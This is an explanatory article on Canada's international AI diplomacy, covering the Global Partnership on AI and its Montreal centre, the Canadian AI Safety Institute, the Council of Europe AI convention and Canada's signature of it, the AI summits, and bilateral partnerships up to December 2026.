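# Canada's international AI diplomacy: the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe convention and the AI summits

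## How Canada takes part in international AI agreements

Canada's federal government works with other states on how to develop, test and govern artificial intelligence. This work dates from 2018, when Canada and France proposed an international panel of AI experts, an idea that became the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in June 2020. Canada later helped negotiate a Council of Europe treaty on AI and signed it, joined the declarations of several AI summits, and in 2026 began to press for a standing international board on AI safety. Most of these undertakings place no legal duty on Canada.

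Canada comes to these talks with more research than industry. It ranks fifth in the world in highly cited publications, according to *Statement on Canada's National AI Strategy* (Toope, 2026). Stephen Toope heads CIFAR, the research organisation that runs the country's AI research chairs program. The main research centres are three national institutes, Mila in Montreal, Amii in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which many governments use as a common reference. American companies train most frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and Chinese companies follow some months behind. Canada has its own developer, Cohere of Toronto, but no company at the frontier. A Canadian statute could govern how firms sell frontier models in Canada but could do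 much less about how they train them in California, which is a large part of why Ottawa cares about international rules.

Canada also belongs to the G7, whose leaders it hosted in 2025, and to the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies that now houses GPAI. It is only an observer at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union. Observers can join treaty negotiations there but cannot vote in the governing committee.

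### Who acts for Canada

The federal cabinet makes Canada's treaties. The constitution does not explicitly give it this power, which is a prerogative inherited from the British Crown (Barnett, 2021, *Canada's Approach to the Treaty-Making Process*). The prime minister represents Canada at leaders' meetings and endorses their declarations. Justin Trudeau held this role until March 2025, and Mark Carney has held it since.

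Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, handles the legal form of international agreements. According to its *Welcome to the Treaty Law Division*, its lawyers prepare the documents for signing and ratifying treaties and keep a registry of arrangements that are not treaties. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the innovation department, is responsible for the substance of AI policy. In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed a dedicated AI minister, Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. Solomon now leads most of the ministerial talks on AI.

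The innovation department also houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), the federal body for research on AI safety. (An American government centre uses the same initials.) The government announced it on 12 November 2024 (CIFAR, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, 2024), with $50 million over five years. CAISI is a research office with no power to license or forbid a model. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing, describes its two streams of work. In one, CIFAR funds outside researchers, who began ten projects in June 2025 on subjects such as misinformation and trustworthy models. In the other, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses. There were 13 of these by the time of the briefing, on subjects including deepfake detection, autonomous AI agents and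 model testing.

Much of CAISI's work is diplomatic as well as scientific. It is a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten government bodies that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Canada and Australia lead the network's research on synthetic content, and CAISI contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint test of models in many languages. These contributions are modest, but they give Canadian officials a technical role beside countries with far larger AI industries. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reported that the national AI strategy of June 2026 pledged $50 million to the institute. This equals its launch budget.

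### Four forms of commitment

An expert partnership is a body that governments join and fund so that specialists can study a problem and advise them. Canada belongs to one called the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI). Members commit to taking part, but they can ignore every recommendation without breaking a rule. If they neglect the partnership, its work suffers, because it can't produce anything without governments' money and researchers' time.

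A binding treaty creates duties in international law only for states that have completed the steps to join it. The only treaty discussed here is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which deals with its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law (the convention). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, which Canada follows, parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so. A party that does nothing is therefore in breach, but the consequences vary. Trade treaties are often backed by tribunals, whereas findings by the United Nations committees that oversee human rights treaties carry moral weight but no legal force, as Barnett notes.

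The texts of the AI summits are political declarations, which governments endorse publicly but which create no legal duty. Under the Government of Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, instruments outside treaty law create "only moral or political commitments". A government that signs a declaration and does not act on it risks embarrassment, and perhaps some loss of credibility the next time it asks others to sign. Their advantage is speed, since leaders can agree on a page of text at a summit without waiting for their legislatures.

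A standing international body has a staff, a budget and a mandate that continue between meetings. Its founding document determines whom it binds. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded by a treaty, and its inspectors enter nuclear sites under further binding agreements. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors global finance for the G20, has a permanent secretariat, but its charter creates no legal obligations, so it relies on peer review and persuasion. Members of a standing body that do not act still have to deal with officials whose job is to press them. Canada's proposed technology stability board would be a body of this kind. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, reported on 3 December 2026 that Solomon believes something must be in place very quickly.

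The Government of Canada's *Treaties not requiring parliamentary approval* (2026), a reply to an international questionnaire, explains that a document's wording and evident intent determine whether it is a treaty. The title is a poor guide because a treaty can be called a convention, protocol or agreement, and an exchange of letters can also be a treaty. In a December 2025 joint statement, Canada and the European Union showed that they did not mean it to be binding by calling themselves "Participants" and listing what they "intend to" do. The distinction matters within Canada because the government's duty to put agreements before the House of Commons covers only treaties.

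### Signature and ratification

A state that signs a treaty formally declares that it supports the treaty and intends to consider joining it. According to Barnett, once Canada has signed, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty's own duties apply only after the state ratifies it, which means accepting those duties as binding, and the treaty comes into force, often after a set number of states have ratified. This can take years. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea drew 119 signatures in 1982, needed 60 ratifications, and took effect only in November 1994. Canada signed it in 1982 and ratified it in 2003.

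In Canada, the responsible minister and the foreign minister normally obtain a mandate from cabinet to negotiate a treaty, then return with the finished text for approval. An Order in Council, a formal decision that the governor general makes on cabinet's advice, authorises the signature. The foreign minister then tables the treaty in the House of Commons with a memorandum on its main obligations, the reasons for joining and the effect on the provinces. The House has 21 sitting days to consider the treaty. Members can debate it and vote on it, but the vote has no legal force. After this period, and once Parliament has passed any laws the treaty requires, another Order in Council authorises ratification, and Canada deposits a document saying that it consents to be bound.

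The 21 days are a minimum wait, and there is no general deadline for ratifying a treaty after signing it. Tabling is a matter of government policy (Barnett calls it a courtesy), and the prime minister can grant an exemption in urgent cases. In October 2025, Mario Simard, a Bloc Québécois member of Parliament, presented a bill for second reading that would require both tabling and the 21-day wait by statute, according to openparliament.ca's record of *An Act to amend the Department of Foreign Affairs, Trade and Development Act* (2025).

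Parliament has more leverage over legislation. A treaty does not change Canadian law by itself, so where existing law falls short, Parliament must pass a statute before the government ratifies, and it can refuse. In 1988 the Senate delayed the bill for the free trade agreement with the United States and forced an election. For many human rights treaties, though, governments have concluded that Canadian law already complies and have ratified without a new act. First, officials at the Department of Justice review existing laws and consult other departments, the provinces and outside groups. The provinces cannot make treaties, but they can delay ratification. When a treaty affects their laws, federal policy is to wait until every affected province and territory supports it. This matters for AI because hospitals, schools and much of consumer protection fall under provincial law.

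Canada has no general AI statute to rely on in such a review. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 to regulate high-impact AI systems, but the bill lapsed in January 2025 when Trudeau had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every government bill still before it.

The measures that ministers brought forward in June 2026 were narrower. Bill C-34 would impose a duty to act responsibly on companies that run AI chatbots (Ridder, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, 2026). They would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and adopt protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). In the same weeks, ministers also brought forward a privacy bill and a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 (Karadeglija, *Here's what you need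 to know about Ottawa's new policies*, 2026). None of these is a general AI law, but the government's new AI strategy promises further legislation over five years (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026), so a fuller statute may follow.

### Agreements with single partners

Canada has also made agreements with individual partners, which differ in how much they emphasize safety, computing and sovereignty. Those with Britain deal most directly with safety. In May 2024 the two governments agreed to share testing expertise, exchange staff and pool computing resources for research (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*). They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, with plans for common security standards, coordinated evaluations and the exchange of sensitive information through Five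 Eyes intelligence channels (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership Council* (2025) is mostly about the adoption of AI by business, shared computing infrastructure and digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign technology, but it also provides for closer contact between CAISI and the EU's AI Office and for exploratory talks on accepting each other's product assessments. Germany is the main partner on sovereignty. The two countries' Sovereign Technology Alliance aims at common AI models, shared infrastructure, access to capital and joint research (Di Felice, *AI for All*, 2026). Canada is also putting $150 million and Germany 100 million euros into LawZero, Bengio's Montreal non-profit, which is trying to build a safer kind of AI model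 (Yoon, *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer*, 2026). Norway has so far agreed only to explore joining the alliance and working with Canada on computing capacity and on frontier models with safety built into their design (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, March 2026).

### Main events, 2018 to December 2026

- December 2018: Canada and France announce plans for an international panel on AI.
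- June 2020: GPAI begins work.
- November 2023: The first AI summit, in the United Kingdom, produces the Bletchley Declaration.
- May 2024: AI summit in Seoul.
- July 2024: GPAI and the OECD combine their work on AI.
- September 2024: The convention opens for signature.
- November 2024: Canada launches CAISI.
- January 2025: The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapses.
- 10 and 11 February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris; Canada signs the convention on the second day.
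- February 2026: AI summit in New Delhi.
- 4 June 2026: Canada publishes its national strategy, AI for All.
- September 2026: Carney signs the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models; Solomon discusses an AI safety organisation with G7 counterparts.
- 9 November 2026: Paris Call on AI safety and security.
- 3 December 2026: Solomon describes the need for a global AI safety board as urgent.

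## The Global Partnership on AI and its Montreal centre

GPAI began as a Canadian and French plan for an AI version of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. The panel's scientists assess published studies, and governments approve the summary line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings afterwards. The partnership that Canada and France launched two years later was looser and spent most of its effort on small applied projects.

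### From study group to partnership

Justin Trudeau and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced the idea on 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted the G7 at Charlevoix in Quebec. In the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the two governments called for an "international study group" that could become "a global point of reference" on AI research and good practice. Its members would include government officials and experts from science, industry and civil society. The group had to be able to work independently, and a task force would recommend its scope and governance by the end of the year.

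By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, on subjects from scientific advances to human rights and geopolitics. In May 2019 Canada and France added a draft declaration of ten shared values and promised a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union had expressed interest by then, which left the United States as the only G7 country not involved.

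A draft fact sheet from this period, the French government's *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, contains the strongest promise in any of the plans, that participating countries would "commit to consider and advance" the panel's observations and conclusions. This would not have been a treaty obligation, but a government that ignored a report would have been under pressure to explain why.

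In the G7's *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), leaders only "acknowledge" the panel, now called the Global Partnership on AI, as an initiative of Canada and France; it did not launch at Biarritz. In October, Macron announced that the OECD would host its secretariat and that Paris and Montreal would each have a centre of expertise, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*.

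### Why the United States stayed out, then joined

Lynne Parker, the American deputy chief technology officer, objected to the group in WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (January 2020). She feared that it would be "too heavy-handed" and hold back useful technology. She also thought it would repeat work at the OECD, which already had a network of AI experts and a set of principles that the United States had endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital minister, told WIRED that there was "a common consensus but for one country". He argued that democracies needed common rules to avoid drifting towards using AI to control their populations, as China does.

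The argument about China persuaded the United States to join. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an opinion article from 27 May, presented the partnership as a way for democracies to shape AI before authoritarian governments did. The administration had also won a concession on GPAI's role in the negotiations. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, said his team had worked hard to make clear that GPAI "would not be a standard-setting or policymaking body", according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). G7 ministers agreed on 28 May to go ahead with the partnership.

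The Global Partnership on AI launched on 15 June 2020. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the founders as the seven G7 countries, Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea and the European Union.

The partnership differed from the proposed panel mainly in its purpose. The panel would have told governments what was known about AI, while GPAI's founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting research and applied projects. The earlier promise to consider and advance the experts' conclusions was dropped. Under GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), membership creates no legally binding obligations, the experts apply existing principles rather than develop "high-level AI norms or policy", and national defence is outside GPAI's scope. One passage still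 comes almost word for word from the climate panel's mandate and tasks GPAI with assessing scientific, technical and socio-economic information on a "comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis". The experts had to write an annual report covering trends in AI, but it was largely a synthesis of their own projects.

American resistance probably explains much of this, and Kratsios took credit for some of it. But it can't fully explain the new name, which Canada and France had adopted nine months before the United States joined.

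### How it worked until 2024

Each project started with volunteer experts. Governments could nominate up to three each, and other experts could put themselves forward. They served unpaid three-year terms as individuals, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put the expected workload at six to eight hours a month. Four expert working groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

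Every year the working groups proposed projects to a steering committee, which under the 2022 terms had six government representatives and six experts. The committee turned the proposals into a work plan and sent it to the council of all member governments. The council's ministers met once a year and its officials three times. If a member objected to a decision, the council settled it by a two-thirds majority.

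The experts alone were responsible for GPAI's reports, and each report carried a disclaimer identifying whose views it contained. Governments therefore did not have to agree with a GPAI report, whereas they approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

The OECD secretariat in Paris served the partnership's member governments, which were expected to split its cost equally. Support centres, funded by their host countries, served the experts. The Montreal centre covered responsible AI and data governance, and the Paris centre, at the French computing institute Inria, covered the other two subjects. In December 2023, members chose a third centre, at Tokyo's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, to work on generative AI.

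### Canada's year in the chair

Canada was the first country to chair the council. Its term began with the Montreal summit of 3 and 4 December 2020, which took place online because of the pandemic. *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (Canadian Manufacturing, 2020) reports that more than 200 experts attended, with 14 ministerial-level participants from nine countries. In *Remarks by Prime Minister Justin Trudeau* (2020), Trudeau admitted that in 2018 "we weren't certain we would be able to pull together something real".

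The two groups that Montreal supported presented their first reports there. Yoshua Bengio co-chaired the responsible AI group, which had 30 members, 63% of them academics. The group said in GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2020) that it wanted a better balance. The data governance group had 27 experts from 17 countries, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020).

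François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's innovation minister, handed the chair to France in Paris on 11 November 2021. His department described the year's projects as "preliminary" in *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (Government of Canada, 2021). The most visible project, the responsible AI group's draft roadmap on AI and climate change, had just reached the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow. These were modest results for a year in the chair, although the experts were part-time volunteers who could rarely meet in person.

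### The Montreal centre

The International Centre of Expertise in Montreal on Artificial Intelligence (CEIMIA) opened with GPAI in June 2020, under the name ICEMAI. Quebec had already offered $5 million in March 2018, three months before the Canada–France statement, to create an international AI organisation in Montreal or attract one there. The federal government committed up to $10 million for the centre and GPAI, bringing the total to as much as $15 million over five years, according to Mila's *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*.

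The governments of Canada and Quebec also signed a memorandum of understanding, modelled on their agreement about Quebec's role at UNESCO. GPAI admits only countries and the European Union, so Quebec could not join. The memorandum lets Quebec recommend experts and take part in Canada's GPAI activities.

The centre then raised money abroad. CEIMIA's *Activity Report*, which runs to March 2024, lists these sums in Canadian dollars:

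| Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $3.3 million | Data justice and data trusts |
| United Kingdom | $2.1 million over three years | A database to support carbon neutrality |
| Singapore | $1.5 million | Privacy-enhancing technologies |
| Centres of excellence in four countries | $584,000 | Joint projects |
| Philanthropic donors | $475,000 | Projects with Canadian experts or poorer countries |
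| International Development Research Centre, a Canadian federal body | $435,000 | Projects for low- and middle-income countries |
| Research commercialisation project | $200,000 | Making French-language content easier to find online |

Britain and Singapore supplied about 80% of the listed money. This was a success for a small Montreal non-profit, but it left the centre dependent on those governments' interest in particular projects.

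The federal–Quebec commitment was for five years, until about 2025. It is unclear how much public money has followed. CEIMIA made finding new funding sources a priority for 2024–2025, and one source has been Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

By March 2024, CEIMIA counted 28 projects with 50 products, 34 of which it classed as practical applications. It had put more than $3.5 million of seed money into the projects, or roughly $125,000 each.

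The Singapore project dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse data together without revealing the underlying personal records. Hospitals in two countries could, for example, study a disease without exchanging patients' files. Under GPAI's rules, experts in the data governance group had to propose a project and get approval from the steering committee and the council before the support centre could collect money and hire contractors. The centre also had to notify governments in advance of any large outside contribution, which a single objection could block. Singapore provided $1.5 million for what CEIMIA calls the first multilateral collaboration to demonstrate the technology. In the year to March 2024, the centre delivered an "introductory technical demonstration".

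It is not clear whether anyone beyond the partners has used the method. A demonstration shows only that a method can work, and CEIMIA also includes adoption among its measures of impact. Adoption would mean, for example, that a health ministry had begun to share data this way.

### The merger with the OECD

The agreement under which the OECD hosted the secretariat, signed by Canada, France and the OECD, was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year trying to negotiate a replacement but failed. They then extended the arrangement by six months and set up a working group of 18 members, which offered two options: keep GPAI as it was but move the secretariat out of the OECD, or combine GPAI with the OECD's own AI work under the GPAI name (GPAI, 2024). In March 2024 the members chose to combine them, and the new partnership began in July.

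| | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 28 countries and the EU (March 2024) | 46 countries and the EU (2026) |
| Decisions | Two-thirds majority if a member objects | Consensus |
| Experts | About 150 | More than 500 |
| Annual fee | 54,000 euros | 20,000 euros for countries outside the OECD; OECD members pay through its core budget |
| Reports under the GPAI name | Experts' own responsibility | Governments must approve them |
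| Montreal centre | Runs support for two working groups | Seat on the steering group; observer at the plenary |

The plenary, where all members meet at least twice a year, is now the main working body. Ministers still meet as a council, and a steering group prepares proposals but does not make decisions.

Canada gained a larger partnership with more secure funding and regained a place among the officials who prepare decisions. In mid-2024 it had no seat on GPAI's steering committee, but its seat on the board of the OECD's AI working party gave it a place on the new steering group for the rest of the year.

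Canada lost its special position in the merger. It had been one of two countries to sign the hosting agreement, and the merged body does not need one. All members now have equal standing, and any of them can block a decision.

The merger changed more for CEIMIA. The OECD secretariat now coordinates the experts. The centre can propose projects to the plenary, but any work it does outside the official programme gets no money from the partnership's budget and must carry a separate "affiliated" brand. Members have three weeks to comment on each such project. Canada remains responsible for funding the centre under the terms of the merger.

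### What the centre has done since

CEIMIA now works with the Paris and Tokyo centres as a network. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* describes a cycle that begins with a workshop where experts and officials choose problems. A "lab" then runs experiments, an "incubator" scales up the projects that find sponsors, and an "academy" turns the results into training.

On 25 November 2025, CEIMIA released a report on interoperability in Ottawa. The term covers two problems. AI systems built by different companies often cannot exchange information, and a company that follows one country's AI rules may have to prove its compliance again in another. *CEIMIA releases report focused on path forward for AI interoperability* (Le Peuch, 2025) describes four roadmaps, one each for governments, companies, standard-setting and international organisations, and civil society.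 Sophie Fallaha, the centre's director, said this might be the last chance to lay common foundations. CEIMIA says it wrote the report independently, with support from Google.org. Google would gain from simpler rules across borders, as would many smaller firms.

In May 2026 the centre was lead organiser of a two-day workshop in Brazil, at the invitation of the Brazilian science ministry. It drew 75 officials and experts from more than fifteen countries, according to CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). They discussed AI literacy, cooperation between countries, control over data, and cultural and linguistic diversity in AI models. The first workshop, in Montreal in 2023, drew nearly 110 people when the partnership had fewer members. Fallaha also said that CEIMIA would align its work with Canada's national AI strategy,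 which came out nine days later. This suggests that the centre is looking to the federal government for its next role and perhaps its next budget.

### Criticisms and replies

Parker's complaint about overlap has held up well. Canada and France replied in 2020 that GPAI would complement the OECD's work, and the two bodies did do different things. The OECD wrote policy analysis, while GPAI's experts ran projects. Yet four years later the members themselves cited reducing duplication as a reason to merge, and wanted to avoid "two separate but overlapping Secretariats".

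The budgets were small. If all 29 members had paid their 54,000 euros, the secretariat would have received under 1.6 million euros a year. CEIMIA argues that a little public money attracts more, and reports that its $3.5 million of seed funding brought in over $7.7 million from others. The centre's own figures measure money raised and products delivered, but not whether any government changed a policy as a result.

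The G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020), an outside assessment, gave Canada full marks on the summit's AI commitment. But leaders had promised only to "continue to explore ways" to share research and bring AI initiatives together, and five other countries also got full marks.

Another objection is that GPAI's advice binds no one. GPAI's defenders can fairly answer that the United States would not have joined a more powerful body, and that a partnership without the country that builds most frontier AI would have had little to offer. The merger has also reduced this weakness in part, because governments must now approve reports that carry the GPAI name, which makes the reports a little harder for them to disown.

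### Did GPAI become the global reference point?

Canada and France used the term "reference point" without qualification in 2018 and 2019. By November 2021 GPAI was describing itself much more narrowly, as a reference point "for specific AI issues".

GPAI has done reasonably well on membership. The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and Senegal as well as the rich democracies. China has never belonged, which is a large gap for a body that meant to speak about AI worldwide. The Quint noted at the launch that some saw the partnership as a means to counter China.

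Other initiatives now do the work that the 2018 statement described, including the international scientific report that Bengio led after his time at GPAI and a 40-member United Nations scientific panel. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, according to Gadget Review's *Despite Explosive US Opposition, UN Gives Green Light to AI Panel*. By July 2026 the panel had published a report, which found that the United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers (The Next Web, 2026). The panel is much closer to the original Canadian and French idea than GPAI is. The United States also opposed the panel, but this time could not delay it.

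## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The convention is the only agreement in Canada's AI diplomacy that could legally bind the country. Canada helped negotiate it and signed it in February 2025, but had not ratified it by October 2026. Only the European Union had ratified it by then, and the convention was not in force.

### How Canada joined the negotiations

The Council of Europe's main work is the European Convention on Human Rights, but countries outside Europe join some of its treaties. Meyer (2024), in *The first international treaty on AI governance*, counted 76 parties to the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime. Canada has been an observer at the Council since April 1996, which brought it into the work on AI. In September 2019 the Council set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty, and Canada, the United States and Japan were among the observers. A second committee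 took over in 2022 to write the treaty.

All 46 member states took part in the talks, along with the European Union and 11 non-members. The non-members were Canada, the United States, Australia, Japan, Israel, the Holy See, Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay (Council of Europe, 2025). Only the member states could vote, but the non-members still had influence because a treaty meant to reach beyond Europe needed their signatures. Hoxtell's interview-based study, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

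Governments drafted the convention in private, at the request of the United States. Companies and civil society groups could comment on drafts and speak at the plenary sessions, but they often had little time to prepare.

Global Affairs Canada and the Department of Justice represented Canada. They ran an online survey, then a public consultation from 27 November 2023 to 10 January 2024. Klein's *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director, 11 Aug. 2023* (2023) encouraged privacy professionals to answer the survey. The Canadian Bar Association's *Council of Europe Treaty Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* urged negotiators to cover the public sector because people's relationships with their governments are "non-voluntary". Under the terms in Global Affairs Canada's *Share your views* (2023), the government would not release submissions or contributors' names, so outsiders can't compare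 what Canadians asked for with what their negotiators sought.

### What Canada argued for

The main dispute was over how far the treaty should cover private companies. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the firms that work for them. It proposed an "opt-in", under which each state could choose to extend the treaty to other companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with an option for states to exempt them.

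Reports from the time put Canada on the American side. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023) named Canada, Britain and Israel as supporters of the US push to cover only public bodies. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) added Japan, and reported that these countries had threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. Hoxtell's interviews also place Canada, Japan and Britain behind the American position.

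Canada's account is much vaguer. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "constructive role" in the talks and mentions only one priority, respect for international law. It does not explain Canada's position on companies, which is puzzling because during the talks the government was asking Parliament to regulate companies' high-impact AI systems through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. Perhaps ministers did not want a treaty to settle the terms before Parliament had. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators had a similar worry. Canada may also have wanted to keep the United States in the treaty, or to avoid promising rules that only the provinces could make.

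Canadian civil society groups and experts objected in an open letter. CAIDP's *CALL FOR ACTION* argues that failing to protect people from all AI harms, whatever their source, would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. This argument is difficult to sustain because the Charter binds governments, not private companies. CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* reports the critics' stronger, practical warning that Canada's stance could endanger its arrangements for receiving personal data from the European Union.

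The United States and the European Union, the two largest negotiators, swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover security uses of AI, partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without taking on meaningful obligations. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU member states had just insisted on a security exemption in their own AI Act. The treaty ended up with a security exemption as well. It is unclear which side Canada took.

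### What the text requires

Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, the Council's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The convention covers AI systems at every stage from design to retirement where they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024).

The convention's seven principles are human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Parties must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to most of them. The word "maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has.

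The duties on risk are more specific. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks from AI systems, in proportion to how severe and likely the harm is. These measures must include monitoring, documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. The convention itself doesn't ban any uses of AI, but each party must consider whether to ban or suspend those it judges incompatible with human rights.

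People whose human rights an AI system violates must have an effective remedy. They must also have somewhere to complain and enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed. A party owes these remedies only so far as its existing international obligations require them and its own legal system allows. Parties must also seek to ensure, as the context warrants, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

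The convention's principles and obligations apply in full to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying the same principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. The American opt-in therefore prevailed, but parties that don't opt in must still take other measures.

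There are three exemptions:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the convention entirely.
- **Research.** The convention does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

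The research exemption excludes much of what worries people about frontier AI. If a company trained a very dangerous model, the convention would hardly apply until the company tested the model on the public or released it. Parties do agree to share information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research.

### A visa system and a hiring tool

Suppose the federal immigration department uses software to sort visa applications, sending simple cases to a fast queue and the rest to officers for closer review. Suppose also that a private retailer in Ontario uses software to rank job applicants, and its managers read only the top fifty applications. Either system could disadvantage people because of their ethnic origin, and the people affected might never find out.

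If Canada ratified, the convention would apply directly to the visa system, even if a contractor built and ran it. Canada would have to assess the risk of discrimination, test the software where appropriate, and keep monitoring it. An independent body with adequate powers and resources would have to oversee compliance. If the sorting substantially informed a refusal and violated the applicant's rights, Canada would have to give the applicant a way to complain and enough information to contest the decision.

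These protections could still be limited for an applicant. International law gives foreigners no general right to enter Canada, so an applicant who was refused would have to point to some other right, such as equality or privacy. The duty to disclose the use of AI covers people "interacting with" an AI system, which may not include someone whose form is sorted by software. If the software also screened for security threats, the government could treat that screening as exempt.

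If Canada applied the convention's obligations to companies, it would need measures that made the retailer's hiring tool subject to similar requirements on risk, discrimination and complaints. If it chose "other appropriate measures", it could try to rely on existing human rights and privacy laws, perhaps with official guidance on hiring software. The rejected applicant might then gain nothing new. The applicant could not sue the retailer under the convention in either case, because the convention's duties fall on states.

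The retailer's location adds another difficulty because provinces regulate most private employers, while Ottawa regulates banks, airlines and a few other industries. The convention lets a federal state enter a reservation that limits its obligations to fit its constitution. The national government must still comply, but for matters under provincial control it need only tell the provinces about the provisions, recommend them and encourage the provinces to act. With this reservation, Canada could ratify without any guarantee that Ontario would change its hiring rules.

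### Why Canada signed five months late

The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the convention on the first day, but Canada did not. *Canada mulls signing up to first global treaty on AI* (Hemmadi, 2024) cites a Global Affairs Canada spokesperson as saying that the government was "pleased with the outcomes" but was still assessing the convention and consulting provinces, territories and Indigenous groups. Yukon supported signing. Quebec and Nova Scotia were studying the text, and British Columbia, New Brunswick and Saskatchewan declined to comment because of recent or coming elections.

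The delay seems to have drawn little criticism. Canadian critics had focused on the exemption for companies, and Meyer wrote in December 2024 that there was no reason to think Canada would not sign. Consultation with the provinces could plausibly explain the five-month wait, since much of the subject falls under their jurisdiction.

Canada signed the convention on 11 February 2025, with Japan, at a ceremony alongside the Paris summit. Mélanie Joly, then foreign minister, said it would strengthen human rights and transatlantic cooperation. By then the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed and Trudeau was about to leave office. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* described the Paris commitments as possibly among his last marks on AI policy.

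Signature alone obliges Canada not to defeat the convention's object and purpose. A law that stripped people of any way to challenge automated government decisions might breach that obligation, but failing to pass an AI law would not. The convention does not yet require Canada to assess AI systems, provide remedies or report to anyone.

### Signatures and ratifications

The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026:

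| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay |
| International organisation (1) | European Union |

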